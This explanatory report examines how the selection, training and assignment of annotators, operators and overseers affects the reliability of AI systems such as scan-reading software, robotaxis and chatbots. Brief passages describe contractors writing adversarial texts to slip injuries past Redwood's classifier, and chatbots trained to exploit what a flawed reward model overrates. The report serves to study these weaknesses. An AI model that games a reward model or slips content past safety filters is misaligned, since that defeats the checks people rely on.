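# How the selection of operators and annotators affects the reliability of high-stakes AI systems

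## Who labels, operates and oversees AI systems, and what selection means

AI systems that read medical scans or drive cars depend on people who prepare the training examples, people who use the systems at work, and people responsible for catching the systems' mistakes. When an error can injure or kill, employers usually screen people for these jobs, assuming that better staff make the system safer. It is hard to test how far this assumption holds, because a good safety record can come from good staff or from a system that stays safe even with bad staff.

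### Three roles around one scanner

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans as an example to show who does what. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

Before the software could do that, an annotator had to outline the blood on archived scans. An annotator is a person who labels, ranks, writes or grades the data that developers use to train or test an AI system. An annotator who regularly mistakes a faint bleed for a shadow can teach the software to do the same, and the error then occurs in every hospital that buys it. If the wrong label is in the test data instead, the software's correct answer is counted as an error.

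An operator is a person who runs an AI system in use and acts on its outputs, such as an emergency doctor who reads a new scan with the software's flags on the screen. A mistake by the doctor occurs at the moment of decision and usually affects one patient.

An overseer's job is to notice the system's failures and stop or correct them. In the hospital, this could be a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. An overseer's mistake typically lets an existing error through, but overruling a correct diagnosis creates a new one.

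These are roles, as Gaube and colleagues stress, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who reads scans with the software and also reports its odd behaviour to the safety officer is both operator and overseer. In other settings, very different people hold the roles. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, describe a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while someone else monitors the conversation for signs of suicidal behaviour. Nobody can recruit patients for their skill, so only the overseers can be selected. They may be experts in the subject, such as doctors, or people trained to spot AI failures, a distinction that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also draws.

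Some jobs fit more than one of these definitions. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, which had not yet determined a probable cause. The worker's task resembled annotation, since it involved looking at a picture and attaching a label, but the label affected what the car did within moments. In the terms used here, the worker was an operator, and also an overseer to the extent that the answer served as a check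 on the car's own reading of the scene.

### Selection happens in stages

A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because an employer attracted, hired or kept different people. Selection can happen at several stages, and the remote-assistance business has at least four. The details are public because Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven self-driving companies in February 2026 and published their replies.

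A company's recruiting choices affect who applies, before any candidate is tested. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators for the job and offers bonuses and equity, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). In her letter for Tesla, Karen Steakley writes that the company prefers candidates who have worked in ride-hailing. Waymo has about half of its agents in the Philippines and half in the United States.

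According to Ryan McNamara's letter for Waymo, agents must have a driving licence and a clean driving record for five years, and must pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour blindness and spatial recognition. Agents in the Philippines also need a set level of English.

After hiring, a company still has to choose who handles which task. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, and its software connects a car only to an agent certified for that type. A US-based team of the most senior agents handles collisions and dealings with the police. Two companies could therefore hire identical staff and still get different results because they assign them differently.

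Finally, selection depends on who stays and who leaves. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, requires remedial training before the agent returns, and makes all agents recertify every six months. These rules can lower the error rate through training, if agents come back better, or through selection, if they quit. An outside observer who sees only the error rate can't tell which happened.

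McNamara says that Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, but he gives no scores. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the spatial test selects people who are better at answering requests from the cars.

### Four routes to the same error rate

Good results can come from training, incentives or design as well as from selection. The training and incentive effect is the improvement in the same people's performance that comes from training them or from what they gain or lose by their work. A design effect is a difference that comes from the system, its interface, its staffing rules or its procedures when the people stay the same.

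Suppose that annotators at most firms mislabel 10 scans in 100, but one firm delivers data with only 3 wrong labels in 100. (These figures are invented.) The firm might test hundreds of applicants and keep the few who are already that accurate. It might hire anybody and train them for a month. It might pay for correct labels, while its competitors pay for fast ones. Or it might hire, train and pay annotators just as other firms do, but have three of them label each scan and take the majority answer.

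Taking the majority label from three annotators can reduce errors even if no individual annotator improves. If each annotator is wrong with probability *p* on a yes-or-no label, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 0.1, this is 0.028, or about 3 in 100. This assumes that annotators err independently, but they often won't, because a faint bleed is hard for everyone to see. The real gain would then be smaller.

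A buyer who sees only the 3 per cent cannot tell these firms apart, but they are vulnerable to different changes. The firm with the gifted annotators needs to retain them, and the one that relies on a bonus has to keep paying it. The firm with the majority vote can replace its staff but cannot drop the second and third readings to save money.

### Reliability, misses and false alarms

Reliability here means how rarely the whole system, including its people, makes a harmful error on the cases it meets in use. A model's accuracy on a test set doesn't measure this, because the test cases may be easier than those in the hospital. The overseer's skill doesn't measure it either, because even an excellent overseer may have no way to intervene. In Austin, the worker gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it, which under this definition is a single error by the whole system, regardless of who was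 to blame.

A detection system can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm about something that isn't. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a study of driverless trains, a miss means that the system overlooks a person, and a false alarm means that it mistakes an object for one, which may make the train brake unnecessarily and run late. A miss is obviously more dangerous, but much of the earlier research that the study reviews found that false alarms harm people's performance and trust more than misses do. The study casts doubt on whether this applies to easy cases, where the human can plainly see the system's mistake.

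Missed failures and false alarms trade off against each other. An overseer who objects at the slightest doubt will miss few failures but raise many false alarms, and a more relaxed overseer will do the reverse, even if both can tell good outputs from bad equally well. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as signal detection, the branch of psychology that separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily that person says "yes". An employer who selects overseers only by the share of failures they catch may be choosing people who object readily rather than people who are good at telling good outputs from bad.

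An overseer who overturns correct results can make a system worse. For example, software might get 100 of 10,000 scans wrong. If an overseer corrects 80 of those errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct results, 20 of the original errors remain and 99 new ones are added, so the total rises from 100 to 119. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm the errors cause. If most of the 99 new errors lead only to an unnecessary second scan, the oversight is probably still worthwhile.

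### Automation bias and agreement between annotators

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output when available evidence contradicts it, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls failing to act an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. A doctor makes an error of omission by not checking a scan carefully because the software flagged nothing, and an error of commission by treating a bleed that the software reported but the scan doesn't show.

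Experts are also prone to automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data-protection authority for its own institutions, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In the Austin incident, the machine instead followed a mistaken human. That is not automation bias, but the remedy of not letting one wrong answer settle the matter may well be similar.

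Annotators' work usually has no answer key to check it against, so employers often compare annotators with one another. Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. It measures consistency, so it can be high even when annotators make the same mistakes.

Percentage agreement can also overstate how consistently annotators label when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of the same 100 scans as showing a bleed, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They agree on only 5 bleeds, and each has marked 5 others that the colleague called clean. If each had marked 10 scans at random, they would still agree on about 82, because both would call most scans clean. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44,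 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### What counts as pressure

"Under pressure" here covers time limits, fatigue, stress and rare failures, which do not always occur together.

The EDPS notes that content moderators, who review posts that software has flagged as harmful, often have seconds for each one. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work, and one of Waymo's usual shifts runs from 9 in the evening to 6 in the morning. Waymo argues that each request is short and that a tired agent can log out at any time, with the software passing the work to someone else. This design is a reasonable response to fatigue, provided that agents feel free to log out. Stress is harder to manage through scheduling. Kahn and colleagues find that an organisation can reduce automation bias and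 still have accidents, especially when its people are under stress.

Counterintuitively, a system that seldom fails can be hard to oversee, because someone who has seen a thousand correct outputs has little reason to check the next one closely. Waymo's agents may face a version of this problem. According to McNamara's letter, the company's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. Agents may therefore get a lot of practice at questions where their reply makes no difference.

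Failures can also be hard to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a silent defect. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or they misread evidence of it.

This makes selection harder, because applicants typically take a test when they are rested, alert and expecting to be tested, conditions very different from the ninth hour of a quiet night shift.

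### Capable people or a forgiving system

One of two opposed views is that reliable systems need unusually capable people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made part of the argument in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which the EDPS discusses. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, and the rest tends to be the difficult part. On this view, automation raises the standard an operator has to meet. Waymo's practice of keeping its hardest cases for its most senior agents fits this view. So do the conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024). Overseers need knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions, which an interface cannot supply.

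The opposite view is that a system which needs unusual people is badly designed. Bainbridge's work supports this view too. Companies install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". If she is right, selecting better operators cannot solve the problem. The EDPS argues that oversight should complement a sound system and must not compensate for a defective one. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe treatments in a number of cases. The providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it, even though their profession is highly selective. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that cockpit interfaces mislead pilots despite their extensive training.

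Both sides can accept that people differ. They disagree about how large those differences are compared with the differences that design makes, and about whether an employer can identify the better people in advance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. A company can be selective about a group that small, but a carmaker that sells driver assistance to the public has to accept whoever buys the car.

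The school-bus case supports both readings. In his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry, asks whether the worker held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice when Waymo had said that its cars can reject it. The licence seems the least likely of these explanations, because the worker was in Michigan and the senator's complaint about foreign licences concerns staff in the Philippines. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so the error was hardly unique to one badly chosen employee.

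In December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo had already told the US road-safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after earlier reports of its cars passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations. These software problems don't excuse the worker's wrong answer. But if the procedure had put the question to two agents and kept the car stopped unless both said "No", the car would have moved only after two wrong answers.

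## How the choice of annotators reaches the trained system

How much the choice of annotators matters depends on which of their mistakes reach the trained system. Some mistakes may disappear before then, but those that remain can end up in every copy of the system.

### From a label to the system's behaviour

The simplest case is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into "bleed" and "no bleed". During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. If annotators mislabel some scans at random, similar scans carry conflicting labels. The classifier then tends to learn the more common label, which is usually right, although a large model can memorise some of the errors. But if all the annotators mistake faint bleeds for shadows, their labels don't conflict, and the classifier matches them best by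 making the same mistake. Two groups of annotators with the same error rate can therefore produce classifiers with very different accuracy.

Developers of chatbots usually add a step. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such comparisons the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A common formula for how annotators choose, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, set out, is

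P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

Here r is the true quality of an answer and β is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random. If the r of answer A is one unit higher than that of answer B, an annotator with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes the same β for every comparison, so a careless annotator's choice counts as much as a careful one's.

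The reward model also scores answers that no annotator compared. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained chatbot can give answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. An error in a few comparisons can then affect the scores of very different answers, and the chatbot's training favours whatever the reward model overrates. The textbook also lists annotator drift, meaning that labels change over time, so choosing annotators carefully at the start of a project isn't enough.

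*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) includes a small comparison that shows how much labels can depend on who gives them. Two groups judged the same 209 pairs of chatbot answers, marking the first answer as better, equal or worse. One group was made up of highly educated employees with several rounds of annotation training, and the other of people hired from the general public. The employees agreed with GPT-4, which served as a third annotator, on 64% of the pairs, and the outside group did so on 44%. GPT-4 can also be wrong, so the employees' labels weren't necessarily more accurate. The groups differed in both education and training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selecting annotators from the effect of training them.

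Label errors also matter in the test set, where they don't change the system's behaviour but mislead the developer who has to decide whether to release it. If annotators who overlook faint bleeds label both the training scans and the test scans, the classifier learns to miss those bleeds and its misses are scored as correct. Using better annotators for the test set alone would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to pay for experts there first.

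### What voting repairs

Majority voting can remove many random errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

Majority voting is an expensive way to make up for less accurate annotators. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, which is still worse than one annotator who is right 90% of the time. It takes nine annotators at 70% to match that, with a majority that is right 90.1% of the time. An employer could pay the better annotator almost nine times as much per label and still save money. On items so hard that annotators are right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. If three annotators are each right 40% of the time, their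 majority is right only 35% of the time.

These figures all assume independent errors. Suppose instead that each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but that they all give the same wrong answer on one item in ten. On the remaining items, each annotator must then be right about 89% of the time, and a majority of three about 97% of the time. Over the whole set, the majority is right on 0.9 × 0.966, or 87%, of the items. Adding annotators raises this figure towards 90% but not above it, because the majority is always wrong on the other 10%.

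Those shared errors are also the hardest to find, since annotators agree on them. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that agreement is evidence that a measurement can be repeated (reliability), but not that it is correct (validity). An employer who keeps the annotators who agree most with their colleagues will therefore keep the shared error, and may dismiss the one person who doesn't make it.

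### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the first deserves more weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's error rates without an answer key. It assumes that each item has one true label, that each annotator's error rates are fixed, and that annotators err independently of one another given the true label. For a yes-or-no task, each annotator has one rate of misses and one of false alarms.

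The calculation starts with the majority labels as a provisional answer key and scores every annotator against it. It then uses the resulting error rates to estimate the probability of each label for each item, which gives the better annotators more influence. These probabilities become the new answer key, and the calculation repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the 95% annotator marks a scan as a bleed and the two 60% annotators mark it as clean. Assume also that half of all scans show a bleed and that each annotator is equally accurate on scans with and without one. If the scan shows a bleed, the chance of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of a bleed is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, so the method labels the scan as a bleed even though two of the three annotators marked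 it as clean.

Annotators' accuracy can be inferred from how often each pair agrees. In this example, the strong annotator agrees with each of the two weak ones on 59% of scans, while the weak ones agree with each other on only 52%. If all three do better than chance, only their true accuracies fit the agreement rates of all three pairs.

The same reasoning fails badly when annotators share errors. If the two weak annotators learn the same faulty rule, they can agree with each other on 90% of scans while each is still right on only 60%. The strong annotator still agrees with each of them on 59%. The estimated accuracies are then about 60% for the strong annotator and about 95% for the two weak ones, reversing their true ranking. An employer who dismissed staff on this basis would dismiss the wrong person. Mixing fifty items with known answers into the ordinary work would be enough to expose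 a reversal that large.

The method also commonly fails in less dramatic ways. It cannot estimate the accuracy of an annotator whose items nobody else labelled, and it gives only a poor estimate of how often someone misses a category that rarely occurs. Items that are difficult for everyone violate the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If a question has no single true answer, the method still produces one and counts everyone who disagrees with it as inaccurate.

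### Choosing among annotators of unequal expertise

Specialists may be excellent on one kind of question and useless on another, so a fixed error rate describes them poorly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call this the expertise problem. In their version of the formula above, β depends on the question as well as the annotator, and the training algorithm has to learn which annotators to query on which questions.

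In one test of how much the choice of annotator matters, four simulated annotators, each with a different area of expertise, taught a program two standard control tasks. The algorithm sent each comparison either to a random annotator or to the one with the most expertise on that comparison. For making a simulated figure walk, the average final reward over five runs was 259 with random selection and 890 with selection by expertise. For balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but the runs varied so much that this result is weak evidence.

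Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that the algorithm in the better condition had access to each annotator's true expertise, which no employer has. Their result therefore estimates what perfect assignment could gain on simple tasks with simulated annotators. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, which is a rough real-world version of assigning work by expertise.

### When the harmful items are rare

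Many safety labels are for rare events, and when an event is rare, even a good annotator's alarms are mostly false. If 100 of 100,000 items are harmful, an annotator who catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones will label 1,089 items harmful, 90 correctly and 999 wrongly. Only about 8% of the items labelled harmful are actually harmful.

As a result, most of the training examples labeled "harmful" are not harmful. The effect on testing is arguably worse. A perfect classifier would agree with only 90 of the 1,089 "harmful" labels, so a developer who trusted the labels would conclude that it misses 92% of all harm.

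The choice of annotators strongly affects the quality of the labels, but employers can easily choose on the wrong measure. If 100 of 100,000 items are harmful, an annotator who catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items has an overall accuracy of 99.0%. Someone who labels everything harmless without looking scores 99.9%. Catching all 100 harmful items, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise the share of flagged items that are harmful only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, while still catching 90, would raise it to 47%.

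Changing the labeling procedure can improve the labels more than either. If a second annotator with the same error rates independently checks everything the first one flagged, about 81 harmful and 10 harmless items remain, so 89% of the "harmful" labels are right. But the two annotators together miss 19 harmful items, compared with 10 for the first alone. Developers can also raise the share of harmful items before anyone labels the data. If 1 item in 10 is harmful, the original annotator's "harmful" labels are right 91% of the time. But somebody has to decide how to find the extra harmful items, and the classifier will be trained mostly on the kinds of harm that person thought of.

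### Redwood Research's injury classifier

A project at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, shows most of these difficulties. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that almost never makes a certain kind of error. A language model continued short excerpts of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block every continuation that introduced or worsened an injury. The team chose injuries because a large group of non-experts could recognise them fairly easily.

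More than 100 people labelled the excerpts, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood checked annotators on ten excerpts with known answers and audited some of their work. To get enough examples of injuries, the team searched for stories with signs of violence, such as the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near bread. About 10% of the main training excerpts contained an injury, compared with 2.4% in ordinary text from the same source. Of the training excerpts, 89% got only one label, so no second annotator could correct a mistake in them.

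The team labelled the test set more carefully, with two people labelling each of the 100,033 excerpts and a more trusted auditor settling their 391 disagreements. The final labels marked 2,447 excerpts as injurious. Each of the four classifier versions the team compared let through two or three of these, and the estimated rate of injurious output fell from about 2.4% without a filter to between 0.002% and 0.005% with one.

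At that level, the labels limit what anyone can measure. The annotators disagreed more than a hundred times as often as a classifier missed an injury. If both annotators overlooked an injury, the auditor never saw the excerpt, and a classifier that also overlooked it was scored as correct. The recorded misses were doubtful too. Across all versions there were four different misses, and the researchers themselves considered only one to be clearly an injury. Another was counted as an injury because a character told to remember a "past life" must have died at some point. If only the clear case counted, three versions would have one miss each, and the last would have none.

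Annotators disagreed 10.2% of the time on adversarial examples, which contractors had written to fool the classifier, compared with 0.39% on ordinary text. The labels were therefore least reliable where the project most needed them. A misunderstanding with the labelling company made this worse. The form for the test set had no "Unsure" option, so annotators had to answer yes or no, and they labelled many borderline examples as injuries.

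It is less clear how much label errors harmed the classifier itself. Ziegler and colleagues think many of its failures came from the small model's limited ability. They also attribute much of the system's reliability to a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. In training, they counted every "Unsure" label as an injury. These choices favour caution over accuracy and probably made the filter less sensitive to individual labelling mistakes, but no threshold could compensate for mistakes in the test labels.

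The project also depended on who wrote the attacks. Most of the contractors' examples implied an injury indirectly, whereas a researcher using the same tool found, after about an hour, an example in which a character's heart explodes and he dies. The contractors' task was to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, which favored vague injuries over blatant ones. The same people might have written better attacks under different instructions, so this difference does not show that researchers make better attackers.

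### Disagreement that is not error

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look the same in the data, since each makes a label differ from the supposed truth, but they need different remedies. Replacing an annotator may fix careless errors, but it will not help when a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, and when the question is subjective, it replaces one opinion with another.

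Harvey and colleagues propose treating annotation as measurement: defining the concept, building an instrument such as a set of instructions, applying it, and checking whether the results are reliable and valid. Most of the difficulty in labeling a brain bleed is in applying the instrument, whereas people dispute the very definition of "harmful", so an employer who selects annotators to label harm is also selecting views about what harm is.

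*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences. Each of 100 people recruited through the online platform Prolific rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The requests were deliberately borderline. For example, one asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a worried parent, a student or someone at risk.

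People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. More educated, male and liberal participants gave lower ones. These effects were systematic but small. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27% in a separate analysis. A person's background is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular request. But when a whole workforce tends to rate in the same direction, the small effects don't average out, and they can decide the label on borderline requests.

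### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratings to argue that much of the apparent difference of opinion between annotators doesn't reflect real opinions. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no view. In the harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. In another dataset, an annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

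In their best-known result, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the requests. To identify these raters, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they divided the variance of the rater's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's ratings. A low ratio indicates consistency. They then split the raters at the median, drew random groups of five for each request, and called a request harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

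The headline figure is hard to reproduce from the paper's appendix. Replacing groups drawn from all raters with groups of consistent raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and replacing them with groups of inconsistent raters changed 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two, 18.7%, is close to the headline figure, and the paper doesn't explain the connection. A developer would apply the filter that keeps consistent raters, and that filter seems to have changed about one label in nine.

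Even the smaller figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary data. Li and colleagues chose requests near the boundary, where a slight change in the ratings can flip a label, and a median split discards half the raters rather than a few bad ones.

The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness, because requests within one theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will show a large variance within the theme and look less consistent than a rater who gives every request about weapons a 90. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have judged by severity instead of by topic. The reactor example doesn't have this problem, because both requests are for the same thing, but the dataset contained only three such pairs. On those, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

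### Filtering raters or keeping their disagreement

The argument for filtering out inconsistent raters is that an answer the same person would not repeat isn't a viewpoint, so it doesn't deserve protection as one. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so counting everyone equally makes the labels more permissive. That is a serious concern where a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm.

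The same 13 points can support the opposite conclusion. A filter that appears to test only for consistency also removes the more lenient raters, leaving the developer with a stricter definition of harm that nobody chose. Li and colleagues regard disagreement as information about how different people understand harm. They found that safety models predicted people's judgements significantly better when adapted to the individual than when aimed at a consensus. Filtering changes the labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether it improves the reward model remains an open question.

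The level of agreement between annotators also affects what a reward model learns. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of text summaries, found that reward models trained on the comparisons with the least agreement consistently did worst. Models trained on high-agreement comparisons did well, but may have learned superficial signs of quality, because people agree most when one summary is obviously better. A developer who keeps only the undisputed comparisons may get a model that handles easy cases well but has learned little about hard ones.

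Much of this dispute goes away if developers distinguish between a person who contradicts himself and two people who contradict each other. They can detect the first by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so screening applicants by background, though cheaper, doesn't seem to work. Repeating items can't reveal that an annotator misreads the instructions the same way every time, so developers still need some trusted labels to catch this.

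When annotators consistently disagree with each other on a question with a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, somebody needs training or replacing. If they disagree about what counts as harmful, the developer has to decide whose judgement the system should follow, and statistics about the annotators can't determine that choice. The developer still has to make it if all the labels are kept. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two answers about as sharply when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. The chatbot then gets roughly the same reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

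## What a selection test can predict

Employers who want annotators, operators or overseers with low error rates have to choose them before seeing them do the job, so they rely on tests, interviews or work histories. The predictive validity of a selection method is the correlation between applicants' scores on it and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Most common methods have a validity between 0.1 and 0.4.

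### The gain from hiring the best scorers

The standard formula for what a test is worth is

expected gain in performance = r × z̄

Here r is the validity and z̄ is the average test score of the people hired, with scores and performance both measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. If scores follow a bell curve and a company hires the top 10%, z̄ is the height of the curve at the cutoff (0.1755) divided by the share of applicants hired (0.10), or 1.755. O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* defines both quantities. A test with a validity of 0.3 then raises the average performance of the people hired by 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations over hiring at random from the same applicants, and a test with a validity of 0.5 raises it by 0.88.

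A company that can't be selective gains little from even a good test. If it hires half its applicants, z̄ falls to 0.80 and a test with a validity of 0.5 gains 0.40, less than the weaker test gained at a 10% hiring rate. If it hires 90%, the same test gains only 0.10. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* applies the same logic to several tests combined into one score, using the validity of the combined score.

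How many errors a gain of 0.53 prevents depends on how much applicants differ. Suppose they would mislabel 10 scans in 100 on average. If the standard deviation among them is 2 scans, selection lowers the average to about 9. If it is 5 scans, the average drops to about 7.

The gain is also only an average. About 29% of the people hired from the top 10% of scorers will still perform worse than the average applicant if the test's validity is 0.3, and about 16% will if it is 0.5. This matters a lot where one overseer works alone at night.

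The formula rests on several assumptions. Performance must rise linearly with the test score, so that an extra point predicts the same gain in performance at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The company must make offers strictly in order of score, and the best applicants must accept, although they are the most likely to have other offers. Finally, r must be the test's validity among all applicants, but a company can usually observe the performance only of the people it hired.

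### Why a useful test can look weak

Suppose a hospital hires only radiologists who did very well on a reading test. Their scores are all close together, so the small differences between them say little about who will do better at work. The hospital may conclude that the test is useless, even though it kept out the people who would have done badly. This is range restriction. The usual correction is

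r(applicants) = U·r / √(1 + (U² − 1)·r²)

where r is the correlation among the people hired and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the hired group's scores. If the observed correlation is 0.20 and applicants vary twice as much as those hired, the corrected validity is 0.40 / √1.12, or 0.38. A U of about 2 is what results when a company hires the best quarter of applicants by this test alone. The correction assumes that the straight-line relation continues among the people the company rejected, whom nobody saw at work.

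The correction to a test's observed validity depends on whether the employer used the test to choose staff. Researchers often give a new test to current employees who were hired by some other method. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates U, the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired, for both cases. If a company hires the top half by the test itself, U is 1.67. If it hires the top half by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, U is only about 1.09. An observed validity of 0.20 should therefore become 0.32 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

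Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had often applied the large correction to studies of both applicants and current employees. They could usually calculate U only for studies of applicants, but about 80% of the studies tested current employees. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive tests, the corrections raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of its studies tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues put the figure at 0.40. They kept a separate correction for supervisors' ratings, which usually serve as the measure of performance, because supervisors often disagree about the same worker.

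### How well common methods predict

The new estimates are mostly well below those in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, the field's standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column below gives the validity that they expect about one setting in ten to fall below for each method.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Re-analysis | Low end |
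|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. In a work-sample test, applicants do tasks from the job. Airport screeners might search X-ray images, for example, and annotators might label a trial batch of items. Methods tied to a particular job predicted job performance best. But work samples and knowledge tests suit only applicants who already have the skills, so a company that trains people after hiring them has to rely on other methods.

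Years of experience was the weakest predictor. Hiring the top 10% of applicants by years of experience would give an expected gain of 0.12 standard deviations in job performance, compared with 0.74 for a structured interview. The 0.12 figure comes from comparing people with more and less experience, so it doesn't show that a complete beginner would do as well as everyone else.

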